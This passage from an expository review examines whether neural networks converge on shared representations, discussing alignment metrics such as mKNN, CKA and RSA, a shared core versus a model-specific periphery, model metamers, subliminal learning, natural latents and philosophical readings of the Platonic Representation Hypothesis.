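The model also suggests that larger networks should share rarer features. In the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same data, the Rosetta neurons of larger models responded more often to code and mathematics. One, in a 6.9-billion-parameter model, picked out JavaScript functions from a collection in six programming languages. Its F1 score, which penalizes both wrong selections and omissions, was 0.98, compared with 0.09 for an unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript.

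### Why fewer matched neurons need not mean less shared information

Dravid and colleagues assume in their model that both networks represent the same features, yet the share of matched neurons falls as the networks grow. The matched features are the most important ones. In the example with β = 2, the first 50 features account for 98.8% of total importance, and the first 100 account for 99.4%. The larger network's matched neurons therefore cover slightly more of the total importance, even though the proportion of its neurons that match has halved.

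Real networks could also share information without sharing neurons, since one network's neurons may combine properties that the other's represent separately. Dravid and colleagues therefore caution that Rosetta neurons don't capture all the computation that models share. Ognev and colleagues' shared dictionary explained almost as much variance in four language models as separate dictionaries did, which suggests that much of what Rosetta neurons miss may also be shared. But the four models were similar in size, so that result doesn't show whether the shared fraction of information changes with scale.

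The falling share of Rosetta neurons could mean that some unmatched neurons represent features the other network lacks, or that the two networks mix the same features differently in their neurons. The neuron counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

### A trend that levels off

Huh and colleagues found that better language models have more neighbor overlap with vision models. Koepke and colleagues checked whether newer models continue this trend. They compared 55 language models with four sizes of DINOv2, using the original gallery of 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and captions. They fitted a line relating benchmark performance to overlap in the 19 language models from the original study, then used it to predict the overlap of 36 newer ones, such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3. They scored the predictions by

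R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the newer models' mean).

A perfect prediction scores 1. Predicting the newer models' average for every model scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. The table also gives results for RSA and CKA after null calibration.

| Benchmark | mKNN, original models | mKNN, newer models | RSA, newer models | CKA, newer models |
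|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext (predicting text) | 0.73 | 0.49 | −0.07 | −0.31 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.26 | −0.42 |
| ARC (science questions) | 0.70 | −0.58 | −0.63 | −0.75 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.43 | −0.66 | −0.62 | −0.49 |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 0.43 | −1.41 | −1.11 | −1.28 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.34 | −1.75 | −1.43 | −1.22 |

With mKNN, the earlier trend partly continues on Wikitext and HellaSwag but not on the four reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. Koepke and colleagues conclude that alignment with vision has leveled off on those four.

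A negative R² alone doesn't establish this. If the line predicts overlaps of 0.16, 0.17 and 0.18 for three new models and the actual values are 0.14, 0.15 and 0.16, R² is −5 even though overlap rises exactly as fast as predicted. The plotted scores are better evidence. Newer models that beat the strongest original model, Llama-3-70B, generally don't overlap more with DINOv2. Smooth curves fitted to the RSA and CKA scores also flatten over the range of the newer models. But the CKA trend was already weak, since the line explained at most 32% of the variance among the original models.

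The partial continuation on Wikitext and HellaSwag also disappeared when Koepke and colleagues repeated the mKNN test separately on 25 recent base models, which had only been pretrained, and 20 models with further training such as instruction tuning. R² was negative for both groups on all six benchmarks. Because the old line fails even for the base models, further training can't be the only reason it fails.

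The choice of benchmark may partly explain this. Adding mathematics to a language model's training data can raise its arithmetic score, but is unlikely to make it arrange picture captions more like a vision model arranges the pictures. The trend held up better on Wikitext and HellaSwag, which are closer to what language models learn in pretraining.

The vision models may also have limited the scores. Overlap leveled off with all four sizes of DINOv2, but Koepke and colleagues did not test what happens when the vision models improve along with the language models. The leveling off also comes from a comparison across many families of language models. Within the four older families that Shi and colleagues examined, calibrated CKA with vision models still rose with size at a fixed depth.

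## Is partial overlap best read as a shared core with a periphery peculiar to each model?

Larger models seem to have more neurons in common, but a smaller fraction of them. One way to describe such partial overlap is to divide each representation into a core of directions that most models have and a periphery of directions that few or no others have. A direction here is a weighted sum of neurons, so a model can have one even if no single neuron corresponds to it. In symbols,

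h(x) = C·c(x) + P·p(x),

where h(x) is a model's representation of input x. The values in c(x) are those that one could calculate from most other models' representations, and the values in p(x) are those that one could not. The matrices C and P place these values in the model's own space and can differ from model to model.

Almost any two models that partly overlap can be described as having a shared core and a periphery peculiar to each. This description is testable only with the added claim that most directions belong clearly to the core or the periphery, with few in between.

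### Evidence for a core

The main evidence comes from Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*. They split the activations in each layer of an image network into principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by variance. They then tried to predict each component from a weighted sum of another network's activations, taken from all its layers at once. A component's universality is

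universality = median(r₁, r₂, …, r_m),

where r_j is the correlation between its predicted and actual values when network j makes the prediction, measured on images left out of the fit.

Chen and Bonner applied this to 20 copies of a ResNet-18 with different initial weights, 19 architectures trained to classify ImageNet, and nine ResNet-50s trained on different tasks, such as classification and solving jigsaw puzzles. These networks had about 229,000 components in total. In all three groups, and at every depth, most components scored near 0 and a small subset scored close to 1.

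The most universal components seem to reflect what the images show. In the penultimate layers of the nine ResNet-50s, the 100 most universal components placed images of people, food, animals and sports in separate clusters. Similarities between images in these components correlated at 0.37 with similarities between the images' captions, compared with 0.00 for the 100 least universal components.

Chen and Bonner also compared the components with brain scans of eight people who had viewed the same 872 images. The more universal a component was, the better the scans predicted it, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.68 in the three groups. Variance explains some of this, since high-variance components tend to be more universal, but correlations of 0.29 to 0.40 remained after controlling for a component's rank. Keeping only the five or ten most universal components of each network slightly raised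 its RSA similarity to the visual cortex.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *universal dimensions of visual representation*, called this result among the strongest evidence yet for the natural abstraction hypothesis. The result fits that hypothesis, but the brain comparison doesn't show that ten directions are enough for the network itself. A network reduced to ten directions would probably distinguish 1,000 classes poorly, even if it matched the brain scans well.

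Counting components also makes the periphery look larger than it is. Chen and Bonner kept every component, so one with almost no variance counts as much as the largest. With only 872 test images, a regression may also fail to predict a weak component even when the other network has it.

Hosseini, Casto and colleagues (2024), in *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for a core among inputs instead of directions. They developed a method for selecting sentences and images on which high-performing models agree strongly or weakly. The models matched human brain responses more closely on the high-agreement inputs, which Hosseini and colleagues interpret as a sign that networks and brains converge on the same representations. This supports the idea that what models share is not arbitrary. But it doesn't show how much of each model's representation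 is shared, and some inputs may be easier to represent consistently.

### How a high score can hide a large periphery

Suppose two models share one direction with a variance of 10, and each also has 20 private directions with a variance of 1, uncorrelated with anything in the other model. Each model's total variance is 30, of which 20, or two thirds, is private. The variances enter CKA as squares, so

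CKA = 10² / (10² + 20 × 1²) = 100/120 ≈ 0.83.

The two models share only one of their 21 directions, and a linear map from one could explain only a third of the other's variance. A reader who saw only the CKA would probably conclude that they were nearly the same. But their neighbor overlap (mKNN) at k = 10 is well under 0.1 if the values are normally distributed and the gallery has 1,024 inputs, because the 20 private directions largely determine which inputs are closest.

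Real models can resemble this example. Koepke and colleagues found that most of the agreement between an image model and a text model lay in their top three directions. The high RSA between the brain and networks reduced to five or ten components may have a similar explanation, since RSA also gives more weight to directions with more variance.

### Can the periphery be idle?

If private directions had no effect on what a network does, they would matter little to a claim of convergence. Braun and colleagues show that this can happen. In a two-layer linear network, the hidden layer of any solution that fits the training data perfectly has the form

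hidden representation = Q·(relevant part of the input) + G·(irrelevant part).

The relevant part is what the task requires. Q can be any matrix that preserves all of it, and G can be almost anything, as long as the output layer can cancel G's effect. Two networks that compute the same function therefore both contain the relevant part, and a linear map can recover it from either. They may contain entirely different portions of the irrelevant part, which form a periphery that doesn't affect the output.

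But Q is also free, so distances can differ between the networks even within the relevant part. In this theory, the networks share the information in the core but not necessarily its geometry.

Nonlinear networks have similar freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognize handwritten digits. They then changed its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted label for any training image. In another construction, they add neurons with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. These neurons respond to the input and would be included in a similarity score, but they don't affect the output.

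Braun and colleagues built these networks deliberately. Training from small initial weights had given the digit network a representation that followed the task. The added neurons also stop being harmless when noise disturbs the weights, because their outgoing weights are then no longer zero. So a periphery can be idle, but this doesn't establish that it is idle in ordinary trained networks.

The theory also raises a problem for regression scores like Chen and Bonner's. In simulations, networks that retained irrelevant information best predicted other networks' representations, even when the two networks computed different functions. A component might therefore score as universal because other networks keep enough of the image to reconstruct it, not because they have a direction for it. This is more likely because Chen and Bonner used all layers at once, and early layers keep much of the image.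 However, scores varied in much the same way when they matched components one to one instead of combining them by regression, so reconstruction can't be the whole explanation.

### Inputs that only one model recognizes

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) generated metamers, which are images that a model treats as equivalent to a given photograph. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the activations at a chosen layer nearly matched those for the photograph. The activations at every later layer then match too, so the model gives both images the same label.

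Metamers made from early layers closely resembled the original photographs. Those made from late layers often looked like noise, and people asked to sort them into 16 categories did little better than chance. This happened with all ten standard image networks tested this way, including five trained on larger datasets.

When Feather and colleagues gave late-layer metamers of a standard ResNet-50 to 28 other image models, the models generally did not recognize them either. Other models did little better with metamers from self-supervised networks. Across models and layers, the metamers that other models recognized were also the ones people recognized, so much of what each network ignores seems to be peculiar to it.

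Feather and colleagues' result is evidence that differences between models can affect their answers. If a second model's answer depended only on directions it shared with the first, both models should give the metamer the same label as the photograph. But this assumes that the two models' directions are related in the same way on noise-like images as on photographs. The result could therefore mean either that private directions influence the answer or that the core is shared only on natural images. In the second case, the periphery might still have no effect on the answer for ordinary photographs.

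Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small changes designed to fool it, made the network's metamers easier for other models to recognize. Feather and colleagues conclude that it removes some of the invariances peculiar to the network. If it had added new ones, the metamers should have become harder for other models to recognize.

Jiralerspong and Bricken found a censorship-related feature in Qwen but not in Llama, a more direct example of a periphery that affects behavior.

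### Traits passed through numbers

Subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, at first looked like even stronger evidence that structure peculiar to each model has real effects. In the experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a "teacher" model receives a prompt such as "You are obsessed with cats" and then continues sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers, which never mention cats, sometimes names the cat as its favorite animal.

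Cloud and colleagues found that the trait largely failed to pass between models with different starting points. They also proved that, under suitable conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student toward the teacher if both began with the same weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the numbers carry the trait through structure unrelated to their meaning, which only models with the same initial weights share. Differences in neuron order can't explain the failed transfer, because reordering a model's neurons wouldn't affect what it learns.

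More recent experiments show that a common starting point isn't necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what the teacher's and student's base models had in common. The table gives their results for Pythia models with 160 million parameters, all trained on the same text. "Clear transfer" means the student gave the teacher's favorite animal a higher probability than any control student did.

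| What the two base models share | Runs with clear transfer | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer was statistically significant in every row and between models of different sizes and architectures, but it was far stronger within a single model. In a second family, OLMo, sharing the training text helped slightly more (a median gain of 3.4 points) than sharing the initial weights (2.1 points). The advantage of using the same model disappeared when students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of its numbers.

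Results for other models vary. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers and the Llama student in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) concluded that there was no transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction.

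Part of the signal may be simple enough for many models to pick up. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched the originals only in how often each number occurred. Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, but OLMo students acquired only 5% to 36%.

Models therefore differ in ways that strongly affect what they learn from the same data, although these differences weaken transfer without preventing it. The differences may not be in the periphery, though. Cloud and colleagues' proof concerns how training changes the weights, and two models that represent every current input with the same directions could still change differently during further training.

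### Other readings of the same overlap

Partial overlap could also be a continuum, with directions that range from nearly universal to nearly private and no boundary between them. The scores that Mahner and colleagues gave to the dimensions of 162 vision models fit this reading. They calculated each score as

score = average over the other models of (cosine similarity with the counterpart)²,

with a correction for chance. The scores ran from 0.0003 to 0.54. Separate decompositions of a single model typically agreed at 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimension fell well short of what full agreement would give.

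The most and least shared dimensions differ in kind. People found 78% of the least shared dimensions uninterpretable, compared with 4% of the most shared. The most shared dimensions mostly separated categories of object, while the least shared mostly varied within categories. Mehrer and colleagues also found most of the difference between seeds within categories. But the less shared dimensions contributed as much to a model's similarity structure as the others did (the correlation between score and contribution was 0.01), so calling them a periphery is misleading if it suggests that they are small.

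The brain may have a similar continuum. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) reports that variance in brain activity falls off as a power law over nearly four orders of magnitude of dimensions, and that people share dimensions far beyond the few with the most variance. A power law has no natural cutoff between a core and a periphery. This is only an analogy for artificial networks, whose variance can be distributed differently.

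Another possibility is that models contain one structure in different coordinates, so that much of the periphery comes from how researchers compare them. Bangachev and colleagues write their model of shared attributes as

f(x) = A·(z(x) ⊙ m(x)) + noise.

Here z(x) uses ones and zeros to mark which shared attributes an input has, m(x) gives their strengths in a particular model, A gives their directions, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. In support of this, they found that features from sparse autoencoders typically align better across models than the original activations do. Language models and text-embedding models also agree more on common words than on rare ones, as one would expect if limited data caused some of the disagreement.

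Gerasimov and colleagues traced unstable autoencoder features to a reproducible subspace, which is another case where features that look private to one model come from the choice of axes. But a shared z(x) can't be the whole explanation if some models lack some attributes, as seems to be the case with the features exclusive to Qwen and Llama. One could add those attributes to the common list and give them a strength of zero in the model that lacks them, but then the structure would be common only by definition.

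In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) propose instead that models form families, each with its own core. They argue that a system's representations depend on its constraints, which for a network include its architecture, data and objective. Systems with similar constraints should then share representations that others lack, just as bees see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't. On this reading, a direction missing from most models may be a good solution to a different problem rather than error or noise.

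Ciernik and colleagues' finding that vision models group by objective supports this view, as does the finding that models of matter group by training data. But almost any pattern of similarity could fit the hypothesis if researchers chose the relevant constraints after seeing the results. Bosch and colleagues also allow that some representations may be universal where all constraints overlap, so their view is compatible with a small common core.

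Average scores make these readings hard to tell apart. A dimension with a perfect match in a third of the other models and none in the rest has an average squared similarity of 0.33, the same as a dimension with a cosine similarity of 0.58 to its counterpart in every model. Chen and Bonner's median hides families even more completely. A component that 40% of the other networks predict perfectly and the rest can't predict at all scores 0, so it would count as private although many networks have it.

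Researchers could avoid this by reporting how many models have each direction. If there were a core and a periphery, these counts would have one peak near the total number of models and another near one. Families of models would add peaks in between, and a continuum would have no clear peaks. Chen and Bonner's scores are closest to a continuum. Most are near 0 and a few are near 1, but they note that many components have intermediate scores, and the number of components declines toward 1 instead of forming a separate group there. Mahner and colleagues also found that leaving out entire families of models largely preserved their ranking by universality (a correlation of 0.83), so no single family accounts for what vision models share.

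## How much divergence can a claim of convergence tolerate?

The differences between two partly overlapping models refute a claim of convergence only if the claim covers the respects in which the models differ. This holds whether the overlap forms a shared core or a continuum. In Huh and colleagues' main result, a comparison of language models with vision models, neighbor overlap (mKNN) rose with capability but reached only 0.16, where 1 would be complete agreement. At that score, an image and its caption shared an average of 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbors, about 16 times as many as chance would give. Huh and colleagues ask whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of "major differences left to explain", but they don't settle the question.

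### Accounting for a low score

Huh and colleagues expect missing information to limit the agreement between images and captions. As a preliminary test, they had a language model shorten detailed image descriptions to various lengths, and the longer versions aligned better with the images. They leave open whether this limit matters in practice. CLIP does well on purely visual tasks even though its training rewards only what images and captions share.

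Huh and colleagues add that robotics has no standard way of representing the world yet, partly because slow, expensive hardware limits the training data. Like missing information, this shortage of data would explain why models differ even if the hypothesis is true. Huh and colleagues also concede that researchers may cause some of the convergence by aiming for humanlike systems and favoring designs that suit the available chips, which would explain why models agree even if the hypothesis is false.

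Some of the gap below 1 could also be noise, since even two runs of the same training recipe disagree. Shi and colleagues prove a bound that would help to measure this. For layers chosen in advance, the expected overlap between recipes A and B satisfies

mKNN(A, B) ≤ √(mKNN(A, A′) × mKNN(B, B′)),

where A′ and B′ are second, independent runs of the same recipes. Suppose two runs of a vision model have an overlap of 0.6 and two runs of a language model have 0.5. The overlap between the vision model and the language model can then be at most 0.55 on average. A score of 0.16 would leave a large gap that variation between runs can't explain.

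### Ordering criteria by strength

Shi and colleagues argue that studies of convergence disagree largely because they apply different tests to the same models. They define an alignment criterion by which relation among inputs it compares, at what scale, how much disagreement it tolerates, and its protocol, which covers the choice of layers, preprocessing and correction for chance. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that meets the first also meets the second.

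When agreement must be exact, many of these relations form a chain, in which each row of the table implies all the rows below it. The CKA and RSA entries refer to squared distances.

| What two models must share | What may still differ | Score that equals 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All distances | Rotation, order of neurons | – |
| Distances up to a common factor | Overall scale | CKA |
| Distances up to a factor and an added constant | Overall scale, constant offset | RSA (Pearson) |
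| The order of all distances | Any increasing curve | RSA with ranks |
| Each input's ranking of the others | The order of distances from different inputs | mKNN at every k |
| Each input's k nearest neighbors | Order within the k, everything beyond | mKNN at that k |
| Groups that neighbor links connect | Links within each group | – |

The order of all pairwise distances determines the minimum spanning tree, but the separate rankings of each input's neighbors do not. For example, two models might both place a dog, a wolf, a truck and a car near the corners of a rectangle. In both, dog and wolf are 1 apart, truck and car are about 1 apart, and wolf and truck are 2 apart. The distance from dog to car is 2.1 in the first model and 1.9 in the second. Each input's ranking of the other three by distance is the same in both models, so mKNN is 1 at every k. But the shortest link between the animals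 and the vehicles is wolf–truck in the first model and dog–car in the second, so the trees differ.

Once criteria tolerate some disagreement, the chain no longer determines which criterion is stronger. If an input's tenth and eleventh neighbors are almost equally far away, a tiny change in distance can swap them, so two models can pass a lenient test of distances but fail a strict test of neighbors. If every distance can change by up to δ, an input's k nearest neighbors are guaranteed to stay the same only if the (k+1)th neighbor is more than 2δ farther away than the kth. Two unrelated but very wide representations can also pass a CKA test while their neighbor overlap is no higher than chance.

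The Platonic Representation Hypothesis belongs at the top of the order. In Huh and colleagues' idealized case, the inner products of two networks differ only by a constant, and the constant cancels in the formula for distance:

‖f(a) − f(b)‖² = ⟨f(a), f(a)⟩ + ⟨f(b), f(b)⟩ − 2⟨f(a), f(b)⟩.

The two networks must therefore agree on every distance. But the evidence, like the claim of the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, concerns only agreement on nearest neighbors, which is one of the weaker forms of agreement.

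A single pair of runs might also meet a criterion by luck. Shi and colleagues call agreement reliable if two independent runs meet the criterion with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%. They call the criterion obstructed if the probability stays clearly lower, for example at 80% or less, under every change in a family, such as adding any amount of data. A claim about where training leads is compatible with differences that shrink with scale, but not with an obstruction. In their linear autoencoders, differences in distance persisted with unlimited data but disappeared with weight decay. This is evidence against the idea that data alone produces convergence, but not against convergence among suitably regularized networks.

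The framework may explain too much. Two studies almost always differ in layer, scale or score, so one could attribute nearly any conflict between them to a difference in criteria. The framework is testable, though, because it makes specific predictions. Shi and colleagues recorded many of these before running their experiments, and several failed.

### Natural latents

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that varied systems come to use the same compact summaries of the world; it includes no claim about distances. LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* adds that these summaries are the concepts people typically use.

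Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a condition under which one model's summary must be present in another's. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between the parts with a latent variable Λ, a quantity that the agent infers instead of observing. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

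- **Mediation:** given Λ, the two parts carry almost no further information about each other, so I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε_med.
- **Redundancy:** either part alone almost determines Λ, so H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε_red and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε_red.

Here I is mutual information and H is entropy, or remaining uncertainty, both in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit.

Suppose Alice's latent meets the redundancy condition and Bob's meets the mediation condition. Then

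H(Λ_Alice | Λ_Bob) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

When the errors are small, Bob's latent nearly determines Alice's, even if Bob's model is otherwise completely different. Given Bob's latent, the uncertainty about Alice's has two parts, one that knowing X₁ would remove and one that would remain. Redundancy limits the remaining part to ε_red. The removable part is at most the sum of the information X₁ gives about X₂ beyond Bob's latent, which is at most ε_med, and the uncertainty about Alice's latent once X₂ is known, which is at most ε_red.

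Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. If Alice wants this guarantee for every latent that Bob might use, her own latent must be natural. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, because either one trivially mediates between the two. So Alice's latent must be recoverable from each part alone.

### Many flips of a biased coin

The worked example is a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000. Bob's latent is the bias. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. Alice's latent is the side that came up more often in the first batch. The first batch determines this exactly, and the second leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about it. The bound is therefore 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Counting the two redundancy errors separately lowers it to 0.058 bits, because the error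 for the first batch is zero.

The two batches favor different sides in only about 1.8% of cases, mostly when the coin is within three percentage points of fair. Single flips are much less predictable. Someone who has seen the whole second batch still has about 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the first flip of the first batch. One model could therefore record every flip and another could record none, but both must contain the favored side if they explain the connection between the batches.

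The models must also agree approximately on the bias itself. Suppose Alice's latent is the share of heads in the first batch, rounded to the nearest tenth. It has about 3.4 bits of entropy, and nearly half a bit of that remains uncertain once the second batch is known. If she rounds to the nearest hundredth, the two batches usually give different values. A claim about natural latents therefore needs a stated precision, just as a claim about neighbors needs a stated k and gallery size.

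### What natural latents allow

The bound concerns what information a representation contains, not how that information is arranged, so it is compatible with most of the documented differences between networks. Two networks can stretch their representations differently, represent numbers on circles of different frequencies, or spread one property over different neurons. Each can also contain any amount of detail that the other lacks, such as its own arrangement of images within a category.

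Two natural latents for the same parts must nearly determine each other, but they need not consist of the same features. One model might track the speed and temperature of a turning gear, while another encodes the same information as speed and the product of speed and temperature. Under a stronger version of the hypothesis, most systems use a roughly discrete set of abstractions, which includes speed and temperature but not arbitrary mixtures of them. Features without a counterpart in other models are evidence against that version if they come from the models and not from the autoencoders that extracted them.

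Many real networks also fall outside the theorem. Language models that differ only in their seed disagree about rare tokens, so they don't make the same predictions. An image classifier can do its task without modeling how one half of a photograph relates to the other, so its representation may not mediate between them. The squared-error classifiers that lost most of the information about car models therefore don't contradict the theorem, but they are evidence against the broader claim that varied systems learn the same abstractions. A defender could reply that each system learns a subset of the common abstractions and can acquire the rest when a task requires them. The classifiers' recovery after fine-tuning supports this reply.

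Critics of the natural abstraction program also object that a guarantee about information ignores how hard the information is to use. A cryptographic one-way permutation gives each message a unique scrambled version, which determines the original but can't feasibly be unscrambled. A model that stored the scrambled version would count as having the latent, although no one could feasibly translate its concept into another model's. Most people who say two systems share a concept mean that translation is reasonably easy.

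A network that copies its input also satisfies the bound, because X₁ is a valid latent, but it has learned nothing. Wentworth and Lorell point out that a natural latent is the smallest mediator, since every other mediator determines it. They therefore expect systems that must pass their predictions through a narrow channel to represent natural latents. This expectation is an intuition about learning that the proof doesn't establish, and the hypothesis could fail if it is wrong. Researchers could train networks to predict one half of a scene from the other through a narrow layer, then test whether a simple decoder can translate between the layers of different networks. If the networks predicted well but the decoders failed, that would count against the useful form of the hypothesis.

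The agents must also agree on how to divide the world into parts. One could describe a group of particles by their positions, or by their center of mass and each particle's offset from it, and the two descriptions may not yield the same natural latents. Defenders reply that physical influence is mostly local, which makes some divisions far more reasonable than others. Critics also complained in 2023 that the program's theorems focused on infinite limits. The 2025 bound addresses this second complaint by including explicit error terms, but it still depends on how the agents divide the world.

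### When a claim absorbs every result

If two models have a low similarity score, a defender of convergence can say that the captions omitted information, the models were too small, their purpose was too narrow, or the measure was too strict. Each explanation is plausible. But if defenders could choose any of them after every result, no result would count against the hypothesis, and we would learn nothing about networks from it.

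One reply is that each explanation implies its own prediction. If missing information limits agreement, richer captions should increase agreement. They did in Koepke and colleagues' experiments, but only up to a point. A defender who attributes the plateau to the captions has to say what kind of caption would increase agreement further.

Huh and colleagues also make predictions that don't depend on similarity scores. They expect training on images to improve language models, and training on text to improve vision models. They expect larger models to produce fewer false statements if the training data are diverse and complete enough. They also suggest a shared representation could help match images with text without paired examples.

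According to Shi and colleagues, Dominik Schnaus and colleagues tested unpaired matching in 2026. Their method rotates one model's representations to fit the other's, using only the shape of each set. On a collection of captioned photographs, the correct match ranked behind 15% of the candidates on average. Random guessing would give about 50%, while CLIP, which learns from pairs, gives 0.06%. The two representations share enough structure for a rough match but not a precise one.

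The method may cause part of that imprecision. In another test, one speech model processed two speakers reading the same sentences. Its unchanged representations were enough to match every sentence correctly across the speakers, but the unpaired method ranked 26.5% of the candidates ahead of the right one.

Researchers can also use theory to predict which differences will appear. Shi and colleagues describe work by Darshil Doshi and colleagues on artificial languages that share the upper levels of a probabilistic grammar. Doshi's group used the best possible predictor for each language to derive when representations should share neighborhoods and when they should also share coordinates. The representations of trained transformers matched these predictions.

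A claim of convergence based on a weaker criterion is safer because it rules out less, so weakening the claim does not by itself answer the charge that it is empty. The Aristotelian hypothesis also needs a fixed scale to be testable. In a large gallery, overlap grew with capability for a very large k but not for k = 10, and the hypothesis is compatible with both results if k is left open. The charge is therefore fair against the loosest claims of convergence, but not against those that specify the relation, scale and tolerance before the experiment.

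### What convergence would show about reality

Even perfect agreement between models might not show that they represent reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* distinguishes two readings of the Platonic hypothesis. The modest reading is that models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their observations. The stronger one is that this convergence is evidence that they are recovering the structure of reality itself. Huh and colleagues invite the stronger reading by comparing their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that science is converging on the truth.

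The disjunction problem is an objection to the stronger reading because correlation alone can't determine whether a state represents "dog" or "dog or wolf at dusk". Teleosemantic theories address this by tying a state's content to its function, so a state represents dogs if its function is to help the system respond to dogs. Classical versions derive such functions from evolution. Neural networks did not evolve, but the philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that learning from feedback can establish functions too.

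A stronger Platonic hypothesis would therefore have to specify which internal states carry content, how the rest of the network uses them, and how they contribute to success or failure at a task. Similarity scores can't establish this, but changing a feature and observing the effect on behavior comes closer, as with the censorship-related feature in Qwen.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* also treats the chance similarity that Gröger and colleagues corrected for as a practical case of the disjunction problem. But the two problems differ, because calibration can remove chance similarity between two models, while the ambiguity about what a state represents would remain even with unlimited data.

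*Reality and Practice* accepts the observed convergence and Huh and colleagues' mathematics, but rejects their Platonic interpretation as unnecessary. The endpoint of convergence in their idealized case is a statistic of how often observations occur together, and the mathematics requires no ideal reality behind it. The paper proposes an alternative based on Wittgenstein's later philosophy, in which categories are useful compressions held together by overlapping resemblances, and human practice connects images with words under physical constraints. On this view, the shared geometry is a snapshot of a practice that changes over time.

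Huh and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They mention scholars who read Plato's allegory as a rejection of any true state of the world, and suggest that the joint distribution of observations could itself be the Platonic reality. If so, the dispute is partly about what to call that distribution.

The source of the common structure is still an empirical question. People choose which photographs to take and what to write, so vision and language models may agree because both learn from those choices. Models of matter, which learn partly from atomic structures, offer only a limited check because people also chose those structures and the methods for calculating their energies. Training models on data from different periods, cultures or instruments would be a better test. If the shared geometry changed with the practice that produced the data, that would favor the reading in *Reality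 and Practice*.

### Claims and possible refutations

The idealized Platonic claim already fails for some combinations of training objectives, such as the two contrastive losses that Shi and colleagues compared. The results in the last column could refute the other claims in the table only if those claims specified a scale, a tolerance and a standard of capability.

| Claim | Divergence it allows | Result that would refute it |
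|---|---|---|
| Platonic, idealized: capable models agree on all distances | Rotation, order of neurons, a constant added to inner products | Models with equally informative inputs keep different distances with unlimited data |
| Platonic, with the stated limits | Also differences due to missing information, low capacity or a narrow purpose | Agreement stops rising, well below the level that variation between runs permits, while information and capacity keep growing |
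| Aristotelian: capable models increasingly share neighbors | Any difference in distances that preserves neighbors | Overlap does not grow with capability at a k and gallery size fixed in advance |
| Global relations: capable models also share links between distant groups | Differences in the lengths of those links | The share of common links beyond nearest neighbors does not grow with capability |
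| Natural abstraction, as information: varied systems contain the same summaries | Different coordinates, distances and private details | Capable networks lack summaries that separate parts of their data each reveal |
| Natural abstraction, as usable concepts: the summaries are easy to translate | Differences that a simple decoder can undo | Networks predict equally well, but simple decoders can't translate between their summaries |
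| Convergence on human practice | Different geometry in models that learn from different practices | Models agree just as closely when their data come from unrelated practices |
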